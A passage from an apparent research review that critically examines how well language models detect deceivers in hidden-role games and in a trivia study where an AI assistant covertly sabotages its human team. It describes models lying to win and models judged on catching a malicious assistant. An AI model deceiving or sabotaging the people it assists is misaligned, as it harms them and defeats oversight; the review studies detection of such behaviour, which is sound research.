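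*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives short rules for the same six games. In Werewolf, two werewolves face a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers. Resistance is Avalon without the special roles, and Chameleon is the word game from the previous section, here with five players. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others have a related one, such as "vacuum cleaner" and "lawn mower". In Spyfall, three players know a secret location and a spy doesn't. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that the others must find by asking up to 15 yes-or-no questions, and afterwards the others try to identify that player.

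The table gives the percentage of the majority's votes that targeted a hidden opponent. Players in Resistance don't vote against a named player, so He and colleagues instead counted how often an honest leader proposed a team without a spy. An asterisk marks a result that is not reliably above chance, meaning that the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is at or below the chance level.

| Model | Werewolf | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider | Resistance |
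|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 77 | 99 | 60 | 82 | 27* | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 88 | 64 | 57 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67 | 84 | 44* | 29* | 20* | 47 |
| Gemma3 27B | 65 | 75 | 51 | 37 | 19* | 20* |
| Gemma3 12B | 59 | 68 | 61 | 32* | 20* | 19* |
| Gemma3 4B | 36* | 40* | 60 | 6* | 44 | 31* |
| Qwen3 32B | 63 | 72 | 51 | 24* | 48 | 20* |
| Qwen3 4B | 37* | 55 | 41* | 24* | 23* | 29 |
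| Qwen3 1.7B | 16* | 38* | 31* | 20* | 75 | 19* |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35* | 46* | 32* | 28* | 19* | 22* |
| Chance | 39–43 | 33–44 | 36–39 | 25 | 25 | 18–26 |

Of the ten models, only GPT-4o reliably beats chance in all six games. Still, exactly half of the 60 results in the same table are reliably above chance. As He and colleagues point out, a model without a reliable advantage isn't necessarily voting at random. In Spyfall, for example, GPT-4o Mini's 44 per cent could come from a modest ability that the sample was too small to confirm.

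Comparing models within the Gemma3 and Qwen3 families, both from 2025, tests the effect of size directly. In Werewolf, Gemma3 scores 36, 59 and 65 per cent at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Qwen3's score rises from 16 to 37 to 63 per cent between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Both families also improve with size in Undercover. Yang and colleagues likewise found that larger models were better at telling werewolves from villagers.

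The claim that detection stays at chance does hold in two narrower cases. None of the three Gemma3 models reliably beats chance in Resistance, and none of the three Qwen3 models does in Chameleon. The Resistance result is more relevant to whether models accumulate evidence, because the game gives players a public record of teams, votes and mission results to use.

#### Why the scores differ so much between games

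In Insider, the smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3 1.7B, comes first with 75 per cent, while GPT-5 Mini scores 27 per cent. Qwen3 1.7B scores higher because its bad play in the first half of the game creates an obvious clue to who the insider is. Its players ask such poor questions that the insider usually has to name the word, and in 80 per cent of these games the insider is the only player to guess correctly. One player then accuses the insider and the others repeat the accusation word for word, so their votes aren't independent. GPT-5 Mini's players find the word together, so a correct guess doesn't reveal who already knew it.

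Some scores are far below chance. Only 16 per cent of Qwen3 1.7B's votes in Werewolf were against a werewolf, compared with the 43 per cent expected from random voting. With 125 votes, the gap is too large to be bad luck. Part of it may come from clumsy play, such as voting against dead players, which He and colleagues count as a miss. Gemma3 4B's score of 6 per cent in Chameleon is also far below chance. Votes that miss this often aren't random. They could result from a misleading cue as easily as from a lack of skill.

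The chance level for Resistance is probably too low, because an honest leader knows that it is not a spy itself. With the standard team sizes, a random team of two has no spy 30 per cent of the time, and a random team of three 10 per cent. If the leader always joins the team and fills the other places at random, these figures rise to 50 and about 17 per cent. Given the mix of team sizes that the published chance levels imply, such a leader would score between 30 and 43 per cent. All three GPT models still do better than that, but Qwen3 4B scores 29 per cent, and the largest Gemma3 and Qwen3 models score about 20 per cent.

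The players' votes on proposed teams show a similar divide. As an honest player, GPT-5 Mini approved 96 per cent of the teams without a spy and 73 per cent of those with one. Qwen3 32B approved nearly all teams, including 99 per cent of those without a spy and 97 per cent of those with one. Gemma3 4B approved teams with a spy more often (99 per cent) than teams without one (78 per cent).

#### How much of a correct vote comes from the seer

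A villager can vote correctly by working out who the werewolves are or by believing a seer who has already found one. To test how much voting accuracy depends on conversation, He and colleagues replayed 270 Werewolf games from the same starting positions without discussion. The seers still learned the results of their inspections but could no longer tell anyone, and 60 per cent of their votes were for a werewolf. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53 to 40 per cent, about the same as the 41 per cent expected from random voting.

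Removing the discussion also removed the chance to reason in writing before a vote, so He and colleagues ran a third version in which each agent wrote down its thoughts privately. GPT-5 Mini's villagers won 96 per cent of games with discussion, 30 per cent without it and 22 per cent with private reasoning instead. Nearly all of the advantage of discussion therefore came from what the other players said. The experiment can't separate the effect of the seer's reports from that of other useful remarks, and it doesn't show that the villagers judged the reports well. It does show that a village can score at chance because it has very little information, since on the first day of a game without discussion an ordinary villager knows only who has died.

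In Resistance, players still have their public record when they can't talk. Without talk, the spies' win rate rises from 59 to 70 per cent, a smaller increase than the werewolves' rise from 56 to 73 per cent.

An agent that accumulates evidence should also vote better as a game goes on. In the ordinary Werewolf games, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 73 per cent on the first day to 86 on the second, and GPT-4o's rose from 72 to 85. Gemma3 27B and Qwen3 32B improved by about as much. GPT-4o Mini barely changed, going from 67 to 68 per cent, and the two 4-billion-parameter models dropped from over 40 per cent to about 15.

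The improvement is weak evidence of accumulation. Each second-day figure is based on fewer than 50 votes. By the second day, the seer has also made a second inspection, so a villager who simply follows the seer would improve too. With two werewolves among six players, a village that eliminates one of its own on the first day has usually lost before it can vote again. Most second-day votes must therefore come from villages that judged well on the first day.

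### The effect of the opponents

A voting score always depends on both the skill of the voters and the skill of the deceivers they face. He and colleagues demonstrated this by accident when they gave GPT-5 Mini a playbook, a page of strategic advice that the model had written for itself from the rules. The playbook recommended "probe votes", which means voting against a player to see who defends them. When only the werewolves had the playbook, they called for probe votes on the first day in 95 per cent of games. Although the villagers had not changed, they then put 82 per cent of their votes on werewolves, up from 68 per cent in ordinary play between two GPT-5 Mini teams.

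When the villagers had the playbook instead, their accuracy dropped to 48 per cent. They sometimes voted to provoke a reaction, so a vote didn't always name the player they suspected most. Scores based on votes don't separate these votes from sincere ones.

Win rates vary even more with the opponent. When GPT-5 Mini played the werewolves, it won 89 per cent of games against villages played by other models but 37 per cent against villages played by GPT-5 Mini.

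This makes it hard to interpret experiments in which one model plays every player. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) reports ten such games with each of three models from 2024, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Three of the ten players were traitors, and the seven "faithful" players had no detective to help them. Each agent kept running notes on its suspicions, alliances and past events. The faithful cast 56 per cent of their votes against traitors when played by DeepSeek-V3, 55 per cent when played by GPT-4o Mini and only 10 per cent when played by GPT-4o.

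Curvo gives no chance level, but the rules imply one. The traitors kill a player before the first vote, so each faithful player then chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, and a random vote has a 37.5 per cent chance of picking a traitor. Results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o Mini varied so much from game to game that ten games leave a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, and neither model is distinguishable from chance. GPT-4o's 10 per cent is clearly worse than chance, and its traitors survived to the end 93 per cent of the time.

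Curvo suggests from this result that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception, but three models and 30 games are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's faithful players faced GPT-4o's traitors, so the 10 per cent could be due to very skilled lying as much as to very poor detection. In He and colleagues' tournament, where GPT-4o faced other models and had a seer on its side, it cast 76 per cent of its votes against werewolves. The traitors in Curvo's games always voted together, which gave the faithful players a clue. But a group that eliminated a faithful player on each of the first two days lost the game, so it had seen only one earlier vote when it cast its last.

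### What win rates add

Win rates measure detection less directly than votes do. In the game Among Us, for example, the crewmates can win without detecting anyone, by finishing their tasks. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game in which models deceive in order to win, without being instructed to make any particular false statement. They used it to compare 18 models and introduced a "Deception Elo", a rating of deceptive ability that has no upper limit. Elo ratings are fitted to wins and losses, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In their post *Among Us*, they conclude that the leading models of the time won more because they were better at deceiving, and that they weren't better at detecting deception.

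Agarwal and colleagues likewise report that models deceive convincingly but are weak at detection. A model can be much better at lying than at catching liars and still catch more of them than a random voter would, so neither result means that detection is at chance. Mirakhor (2026) also casts doubt on using wins to measure deception. In more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 model families, ratings based on wins tracked the crewmates' detection but did not measure the impostors' deception at all.

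A larger experiment found only a loose connection between detecting the deceiver and winning. In the four-player game in Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, three agents share a word, the impostor has a related one, and everyone describes their word before voting. Each honest player picks one of three others, so a random vote is right a third of the time. Over 90,720 games with nine models, the impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8 to 69.0 per cent. Models that identified the impostor more accurately tended to do better (correlation about 0.61), but there were too few models to rule out chance (p = 0.17). A player's place in the network of who voted for whom was a better guide to that player's influence than accuracy was. This makes sense because an honest player who has found the impostor can still lose if the others vote differently. Fu also found that agents who knew about their teams coordinated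 worse than agents who didn't.

The most recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a longer and more complicated relative of Werewolf. A Demon kills a player each night, and the good team must execute the Demon to win. Most players have a special power, and some of the information good players receive is false. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it should win about 92 per cent of games between them. Because the rating combines games on both sides, it doesn't show how much of this lead comes from better detection and how much from better lying. It also gives no chance level, so it can rank the models but can't show how often a good team's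 suspicions are right.

Individual games show more about how good teams reason. In one, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. One of the Demon's teammates, whose power had already served its purpose, suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed him, and a good player whose role reveals dead players' identities confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

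The good players had checked the accusation against reliable evidence and remembered the result on later days, but they failed to consider that an evil player might accuse a partner on purpose. The observer in the worked Avalon example has the same weakness, because it assumes that Evil players rarely accuse their partners.

In another game, the outcome depended on a test that the evil team controlled. Opus 4.6 played the good team, which had correctly identified the Demon. One of the Demon's teammates could become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined the accusers and proposed that, if the game continued after the execution, they should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint the next day. That player really was the Saint, a good role whose execution makes the good team lose immediately, and he agreed. He expected the Demon's death to end the game, so he was prepared to treat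 its continuation as evidence against himself. But the game would also continue if the teammate who proposed the test became the new Demon.

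## Beliefs that agents report during play

An agent doesn't always vote for the player it most suspects, so some researchers ask agents during the game who holds which role. This method, called belief elicitation, also produces much more data, because an agent votes once per in-game day but can answer a question after every remark.

The beliefs that agents report usually contain some information about who the deceivers are. But they are often far too confident, and in harder games they can be no more accurate than suspecting everyone equally.

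### Asking without disturbing the game

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a procedure for questioning agents during seven-player games of Mafia. After each public statement, the software copies each living agent's conversation, which contains the agent's instructions and everything it has seen of the game. The software adds a question to each copy, and the model answers in a fixed format. The game then continues from the original conversations, which contain neither the questions nor the answers.

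In one question, the agent ranks the living players by suspicion and gives each a score. In another, it gives each player's role and a confidence from 0 to 100. The agent may also have to predict who suspects it or state what it plans to do next.

Karpov and colleagues checked whether the questions affected the game. They searched 113,794 messages in the agents' working histories for traces of the questions and found none. They also compared 120 games with questions to 120 without. The mafia won 84 of the games with questions and 89 of those without. This difference of about 4 percentage points is well within the margin of error, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of 15 points.

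Other designs make the questions part of the game. In the Werewolf games of Agarwal and colleagues, every listener rates every statement for deceit, and the ratings update running suspicion scores that shape later decisions. Having to rate each remark may make an agent play more suspiciously than it otherwise would.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of role guesses that are right. The result depends on how researchers score an agent that declines to guess. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) questions players of Secret Hitler privately after each round and counts the answer "Unknown" as wrong. If the guess is about a fascist, "Unknown" also counts as a complete success for that player's deception. A model that often answers "Unknown" therefore appears bad at detecting deception, and its fascist opponents appear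 good at deceiving it.

When agents state probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. The truth is 1 for a deceiver and 0 for anyone else, and lower scores are better. For example:

- An agent gives Hugo a 0.8 chance of being a werewolf, and he is one: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- It gives Iris a 0.3 chance, and she is a villager: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

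The agent's Brier score is the average, 0.065. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. A useful detective has to score lower than an agent that knows only the rules. If two of its six fellow players are deceivers, such an agent can score 0.22 by giving each of them a probability of one-third.

Measuring calibration requires many answers. Researchers group the stated probabilities that a player is a deceiver into bands, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average probability in each band with the share of players in that band who were deceivers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

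### Judging single statements in Werewolf

Agarwal and colleagues asked agents about statements instead of roles. In 100 eight-player games, each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive, and the listeners judged the same statement. The study treated the speaker's answer as the truth. Of the statements that listeners called deceptive, 71 to 73 per cent were also deceptive according to the speaker. Overall, the listeners' judgements were right about 52 per cent of the time.

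Neither figure is impressive, because speakers labelled 69.4 per cent of all statements deceptive. A listener who always answered "deceptive" would be right about 69 per cent of the time, well above the reported accuracy of 52 per cent. Random judgements would have a precision of about 69 per cent, close to the reported 71 to 73 per cent.

The published counts of right and wrong judgements don't match the headline figures and are slightly more favourable, implying an accuracy of 57 per cent and a precision of 77 per cent. By these counts, listeners flagged 57 per cent of the deceptive statements and 44 per cent of the honest ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Their numerical suspicion scores were less useful. The Brier scores were between 0.26 and 0.29, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

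A larger problem is that speakers on both sides labelled most of their own statements deceptive. In one table, villagers did so for 107 of 150 statements and werewolves for 56 of 74, although the abstract gives a much lower rate of 31 per cent for werewolves. The label covers leaving something out as well as lying, and villagers often admitted to hedging or holding back. The measure therefore has little to do with finding werewolves. By the counts in that table, a listener who knew every role and flagged only the werewolves' statements would be right 39 per cent of the time.

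#### Why suspicion of the werewolves rose

Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52 per cent in the early rounds to 62 per cent at the end, while suspicion of the villagers and the doctor stayed at about 44 to 46 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence accumulates as the players interact.

Repeated accusations could produce the same curve. If the seer finds a werewolf on the second night and reveals it, the other players may repeat the accusation for the rest of the game. Suspicion of that werewolf would keep rising, although the players had only one piece of evidence. Players did respond to the seer's revelations, since average suspicion of the seer fell from 57 per cent before a revelation to 49 per cent afterwards. The accusations must have been better than random, or suspicion of the villagers would have risen too, but players could have made them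 without reviewing the whole game.

The later averages may also come from different games than the earlier ones. Suspicion of the werewolves grew by about 1.6 percentage points per round, so a rise of 10 points would take about six rounds. The average game had only 2.6 rounds of voting, so the last points on the curve must come from a few long games, and a game may last longer because the villagers already suspected the right players. Following the same games from round to round would avoid this problem.

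Another table, which breaks down average suspicion at the end of the game by who was judging whom, supports the opposite conclusion. Villagers' suspicion of werewolves averaged 46 per cent, lower than their suspicion of the seer (54 per cent) or the doctor (52 per cent). The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers 10. Agarwal and colleagues don't name the model that played, so the results can't show whether a larger one would have done better.

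### Beliefs about impostors in Among Us

Mirakhor's 8,700 games of Among Us use a text version called AmongUs-X and 21 models from seven families. At each meeting, each agent states the probability that each other player is an impostor, once before the discussion and again just before the vote. For the 11 models with public weights, the software also prompts the model with "Is this player the impostor?" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

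Mirakhor derives eight measures from these answers and the game's records. They cover the accuracy of beliefs, how far impostors lower suspicion of themselves, each speaker's influence on voting intentions, how much beliefs change during a meeting, agreement within a team, the truth of claims about location, coordination without private messages, and the balance between making progress and staying alive. The accuracy measure, called detection skill, is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

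The table compares crewmates' average detection skill with the score for equal suspicion, which an agent would get if it knew the number of impostors and suspected all the other players equally. In these games, one model played every role.

| Game | Equal suspicion | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.76 | 0.75 |
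| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With a second impostor, the models lose their whole advantage over a baseline that suspects every player equally, although Mirakhor calls the fall in detection skill modest and describes detection in Among Us as solved. Two impostors can vouch for each other, and one can look innocent while the group pursues the other. Crewmates may still know something in these harder games, because an agent can rank the players correctly and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too extreme.

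The software also helps the crewmates. It checks claims about location against its own records and adds a note to the listeners' instructions when it finds a lie. It also marks murders that an agent has witnessed. These aids let Mirakhor study persuasion without the errors that agents usually make about their own movements, but the software therefore does part of the detecting.

An agent that suspected every player equally would score about 0.80 across the four types of game. Most of the models scored below that, again in games where each model played every role.

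| Model | Detection skill | Alibi grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
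| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Detection improves with size in the Llama and Gemma families, and the largest models in both clearly beat equal suspicion. It does not improve with size in Qwen3, whose 32-billion-parameter model does slightly worse than its 4-billion-parameter model and no better than equal suspicion. Qwen3 did improve sharply with size in a different game, Werewolf, in the votes that He and colleagues counted.

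#### Alibi grounding

Alibi grounding compares the rooms a player claims to have visited with the rooms the player did visit. It divides the number of rooms on both lists by the number of rooms on either list. A player who visited Admin, Storage and Electrical but claims to have been in Admin and the Reactor scores 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A player who visited four rooms and truthfully mentions two of them scores 0.5. A player can therefore score low by saying little as well as by lying, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has one of the lowest grounding scores even though it has the highest detection skill.

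Grounding affects detection because a false alibi is evidence of guilt only if honest players rarely give one. In an earlier version of the game, Mirakhor found that agents mentioned rooms they had never visited at a rate of 60 per cent when they had no memory and 65 per cent when they kept free-form notes. The rate fell to 8 per cent once agents had to fill in a fixed form listing their movements and what they had seen. With the free-form notes, a crewmate who caught another player in a false statement about location would have learned very little about whether that player was guilty.

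#### The calibration result

Mirakhor's conclusion that crewmates' beliefs are almost perfectly calibrated rests on data that can't be what they are supposed to be. In games between different models, the expected calibration error for stated probabilities was only 0.009. This figure comes from 4.2 million beliefs in 6,798 games, which is far too many. It amounts to more than 600 per game, when one round of questions to five crewmates about six other players produces 30. The share of beliefs about actual impostors is also too low. According to the thesis, it was between 2 and 6 per cent for each model, but impostors make up at least a fifth of a crewmate's fellow players in these games. With so few impostors in the data, an agent that always answered zero would appear well calibrated too.

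In games where a model played against itself, the share of impostors was plausible, at 27 to 31 per cent. The calibration error in these games was 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for the yes-or-no question. Mirakhor attributes these errors to the smaller samples, but each model supplied thousands of beliefs, too many for chance to explain errors of this size. Calibration also varied widely between models, with an error of 0.017 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B.

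Mirakhor also concludes that better detectives revise their beliefs more decisively after a discussion, which would fit the view that agents detect deception by accumulating evidence. However, in the games that models played against themselves, the better detectives tended to change their beliefs slightly less (a correlation of 0.35 between detection skill and belief stability). With 21 models, that correlation could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support a conclusion either way.

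### Confidently wrong

Karpov and colleagues report that agents were overconfident. In 30 Russian-language games played by a DeepSeek model, innocent agents made 722 role guesses with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent. These guesses had an average confidence of 89.6 per cent, but only 61.4 per cent were right. GPT-4o Mini did worse in a separate set of games, with an average confidence of 86.5 per cent and an accuracy of 49 per cent. Each guess named an exact role, so in some of the errors an agent may have mistaken a doctor for an ordinary villager.

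The DeepSeek agents became better at naming the mafia as the game went on. In the opening round, they answered "Unknown" 92 per cent of the time and identified 1.5 per cent of the mafia. In the second round, they identified 62.5 per cent, based on answers from only 20 of the 30 games. Much of the increase must come from agents guessing instead of answering "Unknown". An agent could also improve by accepting a detective's announcement. The increase is consistent with agents accumulating evidence but doesn't establish that they do.

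Overconfidence also appears in games without conversation. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a form of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king is the Regent at first, but from the fourth turn each player may secretly transfer the title to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each opposing piece was to be the Regent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made 62 captures in which it had given the captured piece at least a 50 per cent chance of being the Regent. A calibrated player would be expected to be right in at least 31 of those captures, but the model was right in only one.

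Captures are a biased sample because a piece within easy reach is less likely to be the Regent, and because a correct capture ends the game, so each game can have at most one. Gemini's stated probabilities did not allow for this, as a good player's would. Over all its captures, its Brier score was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 it would have got by spreading the probability equally over the opponent's pieces. Joshi found a weaker form of the same pattern in four other set-ups with other models, but each had no more than 24 such captures. The same Gemini model had also come last for calibration in another researcher's comparison of 15 models, so it may be an extreme case.

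The opponent in this game was a simple program with a fixed strategy. It didn't argue, accuse anyone or adapt to the model's beliefs, so persuasion by a skilled liar can't explain the model's overconfidence, though it might in Mafia.

### Comparisons with people and simple programs

Bauer has a language model play Secret Hitler with four copies of a program that keeps a reputation score between −5 and 5 for every other player. The program revises each score based on that player's actions, for example after a fascist policy. This is a crude form of evidence accumulation that requires no understanding of the conversation.

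A separate comparison uses recorded games between expert human players. Bauer places a model in a position from the end of a game and checks whether it would vote for the proposed government, as the expert did. A rule-based program agreed with the experts 86.7 per cent of the time, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 59.7 per cent.

The rule-based program always votes yes when it plays a liberal, so its high agreement with the experts didn't come from identifying roles. It suggests that experts usually vote yes in these positions. A model that voted no because it was more suspicious than the experts would score lower, even if its suspicions were correct. Agreement with human votes is therefore a poor substitute for asking the model to identify each player's role.

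Bauer also varied how the models prepared their decisions. Some reasoned step by step before acting, some were given notes of their earlier reflections and choices, and some used both techniques. Neither technique improved performance, and win rates for the fascist roles were up to 23.2 per cent lower. Fascists who reasoned step by step could give away information they needed to hide. The result covers performance in the whole game, so the liberals may have identified roles better without winning more.

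In AmongUs-X, reasoning was associated with slightly more accurate beliefs. Mirakhor tested three models with and without their built-in reasoning mode, and all three detected deception better with it. Detection skill rose from 0.845 to 0.856 for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 0.809 to 0.822 for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 0.818 to 0.851 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### From reported belief to vote

An agent's reported suspicion usually predicts its vote. In the DeepSeek games of Karpov and colleagues, agents voted against the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases (86 per cent). Random votes would have matched 23.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 99 per cent for GPT-4o Mini, but 60 per cent in another set of DeepSeek games in several languages, which contained only 47 votes.

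These figures are much higher than the 21 per cent agreement that Gao and colleagues found with beliefs tracked outside the language model. A model may well agree more often with its own latest answer than with a separate calculation.

In one game, two agents voted against players they had identified as villagers. Logan and Finley, the two mafia members, criticised what Gray had said about the first night, and other players repeated the criticism. Bailey, an innocent agent, then moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects. When asked separately, Bailey still called Gray a villager, with its confidence down only from 80 to 75, but it voted against Gray, as did four others. Gray had privately identified Logan as mafia and Bailey as a villager, yet voted against Bailey.

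Bailey's vote matched its ranking but contradicted its role guess, so the gap between belief and vote depends on which question researchers ask. A match between report and vote also doesn't show that the agent reasoned well. An agent that always suspects the player others have just accused will name that player when asked and then vote accordingly. Its report and vote will agree because the same shallow heuristic produced both.

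Karpov and colleagues also tested whether a different vote would have saved the villagers. They went back to eight points where an agent had voted against an innocent player, replaced its statement and vote with alternatives, and let the games continue. At three of these points, the agent had correctly named a mafia member before voting. The villagers won 3 of the 60 continuations from those three points, and 6 of the 100 from the other five, where the agent had named none. One agent's correct belief did little to help the villagers when it didn't change anyone else's vote, though the eight points came from only four games.

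### Whether asking creates the belief

Questioning a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the game, but it can't show that the agent held the belief before being asked. The agent votes later, from a conversation that doesn't contain the copy's answer. If the agent would otherwise have voted with the majority without considering anyone's role, a question about roles may prompt reasoning that plays no part in its vote.

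Some answers are clearly not settled beliefs. Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points and compared every pair of answers from the same point. In 42 of the 90 pairs, the two answers named different top suspects. Most of these disagreements came from the introductions, when the agents had almost no evidence but still had to rank the players. The answers always agreed in the two voting phases and the one discussion tested. Nine points are too few to show how stable reports usually are, but the question itself may produce the suspicions that agents report, especially early ones.

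The form of the question also matters. When Mirakhor's agents gave a probability in writing and also answered yes or no about the same player, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.34. The written probabilities were more extreme and, on average, 8 percentage points higher. Because the two methods give different probabilities for the same player, at least one must distort whatever belief the agent has.

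Reports from deceivers need even more caution, because a werewolf may answer a private question as the villager it is pretending to be. Most of the accuracy figures above therefore come from innocent players. Even innocent players' answers can depend on their earlier ones, because the software of Karpov and colleagues can show an agent its previous answers when asking the next question. An agent that sees it suspected Gray a minute ago may repeat the suspicion to stay consistent, and its record would then look like a belief carried forward through the game.

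Questioning agents outside the game creates a different distortion. Joshi found that two models looked 28 and 41 percentage points better when asked about isolated chess positions than they were during play.

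## Role judgements from fixed game records

Agents change a game by playing it, so two models rarely judge the same evidence. Researchers can avoid this by giving every model the same record of a finished game, or of its first few rounds, and asking who the deceivers are. They can then vary the length of the record to see whether the answers improve.

Unlike a player, a model reading a game record can't ask a suspect to explain a vote, or accuse someone to see who objects. A wrong answer has no consequences for the model, and the deceivers were trying to fool the other players, whose suspicions the model may not share. Accuracy on records therefore shows how well a model interprets evidence that others have brought out, but not whether it would have brought it out itself.

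### Ten rounds, five rounds or one

The most direct test of whether seeing more behaviour helps detection uses a trivia game rather than a hidden-role game. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) used records of 25 teams, each made up of three people and an AI assistant. Each team played 25 rounds, and in each round the assistant suggested an answer but sent no messages. The assistant tried to help in the first ten rounds and to make the team fail in the last 15, sometimes holding back to keep the team's trust. Across all teams, it attacked in 260 of those last 375 rounds.

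The models read the team's chat, everyone's answers, the difficulty of each question and how much weight each person gave to each teammate's opinion, but not the questions themselves. They then judged whether the assistant was helpful or malicious. Half of the ten-round and five-round records came from the helpful phase, so random guesses would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

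| Model | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with written reasoning | 69.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, without written reasoning | – | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on 50 examples | – | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | – |

With only one round, every model without extra training called the assistant's behaviour normal in every case. Going from one round to five therefore made a great difference, but o3 and GPT-4.1 did about as well with five rounds as with ten. Perhaps five rounds already contained most of the usable evidence. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest gain from ten rounds, because 50 records leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

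It is unclear how hard the task was. Musaffar and colleagues write that the models couldn't see the correct answers, but the instructions printed in their paper list the correct option for every round. A model that had this information could simply count the assistant's mistakes.

The results for single rounds fit that possibility. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini caught every attack and wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of the other rounds. Flagging every wrong answer would give a similar result, since an honest assistant also makes mistakes. The untrained models may have noticed the mistakes too, but not treated a single one as proof of bad intent. Musaffar and colleagues call this reluctance a "benign bias" and compare it to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with people too readily, but a high threshold for accusing anyone would produce the same behaviour.

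They combined single rounds by counting how many the trained model had flagged, and called the assistant malicious once the count passed a threshold. If false flags were independent, a helpful assistant would be flagged at least once in 86 per cent of ten-round stretches, but three or more times in only 26 per cent. Accuracy peaked at about 78 per cent with a threshold of three. The surrounding software, rather than the model, kept this tally, which is a simple form of evidence accumulation.

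Musaffar and colleagues also removed the question difficulty and the influence weights from the ten-round records. o3 got worse, while the other three models improved and GPT-4o rose above chance. The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning led o3 to rely too much on secondary details. But o3 may have been using the details well, because a wrong answer to an easy question is better evidence of sabotage than a wrong answer to a hard one. The influence weights could instead have let o3 copy the team's distrust of the assistant. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both kinds of information were removed at once.

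The effect of written reasoning is equally uncertain. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 69 per cent on ten rounds with written reasoning and 50 per cent on five rounds without it, so either the reasoning or the extra rounds could explain the difference. All the helpful records also come from early in a game and all the malicious ones from later, so a model trained on examples could have learned to recognise a team that was getting tired or used to the game.

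### Mafia transcripts cut off after each day

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, transcripts of Mafia games up to a chosen day and asked it to name two suspects (*Hidden in Plain Text*). The transcripts left out the roles of players who had been voted out. In 35 of the games, GPT-4o played all ten players, two of whom were mafia. Another 28 games were between people. The table shows the percentage of the time that at least one of the two suspects was mafia.

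| Games | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o players | 31 | 51 | 69 | 78 | 38 |
| Human players | 46 | 57 | 74 | 63 | 40 |

GPT-4 Turbo was no better than chance on the first day and improved as the record grew. Of the GPT-4o games, 32 lasted until the third day, so the loss of short games explains little of the improvement up to that point. The rules explain some of it, because the mafia kill only bystanders at night and each victim can be ruled out as a suspect. A reader who ruled out two victims and picked two of the other eight players at random would find at least one mafia member 46 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when picking from all ten. GPT-4 Turbo's 69 per cent is well above both.

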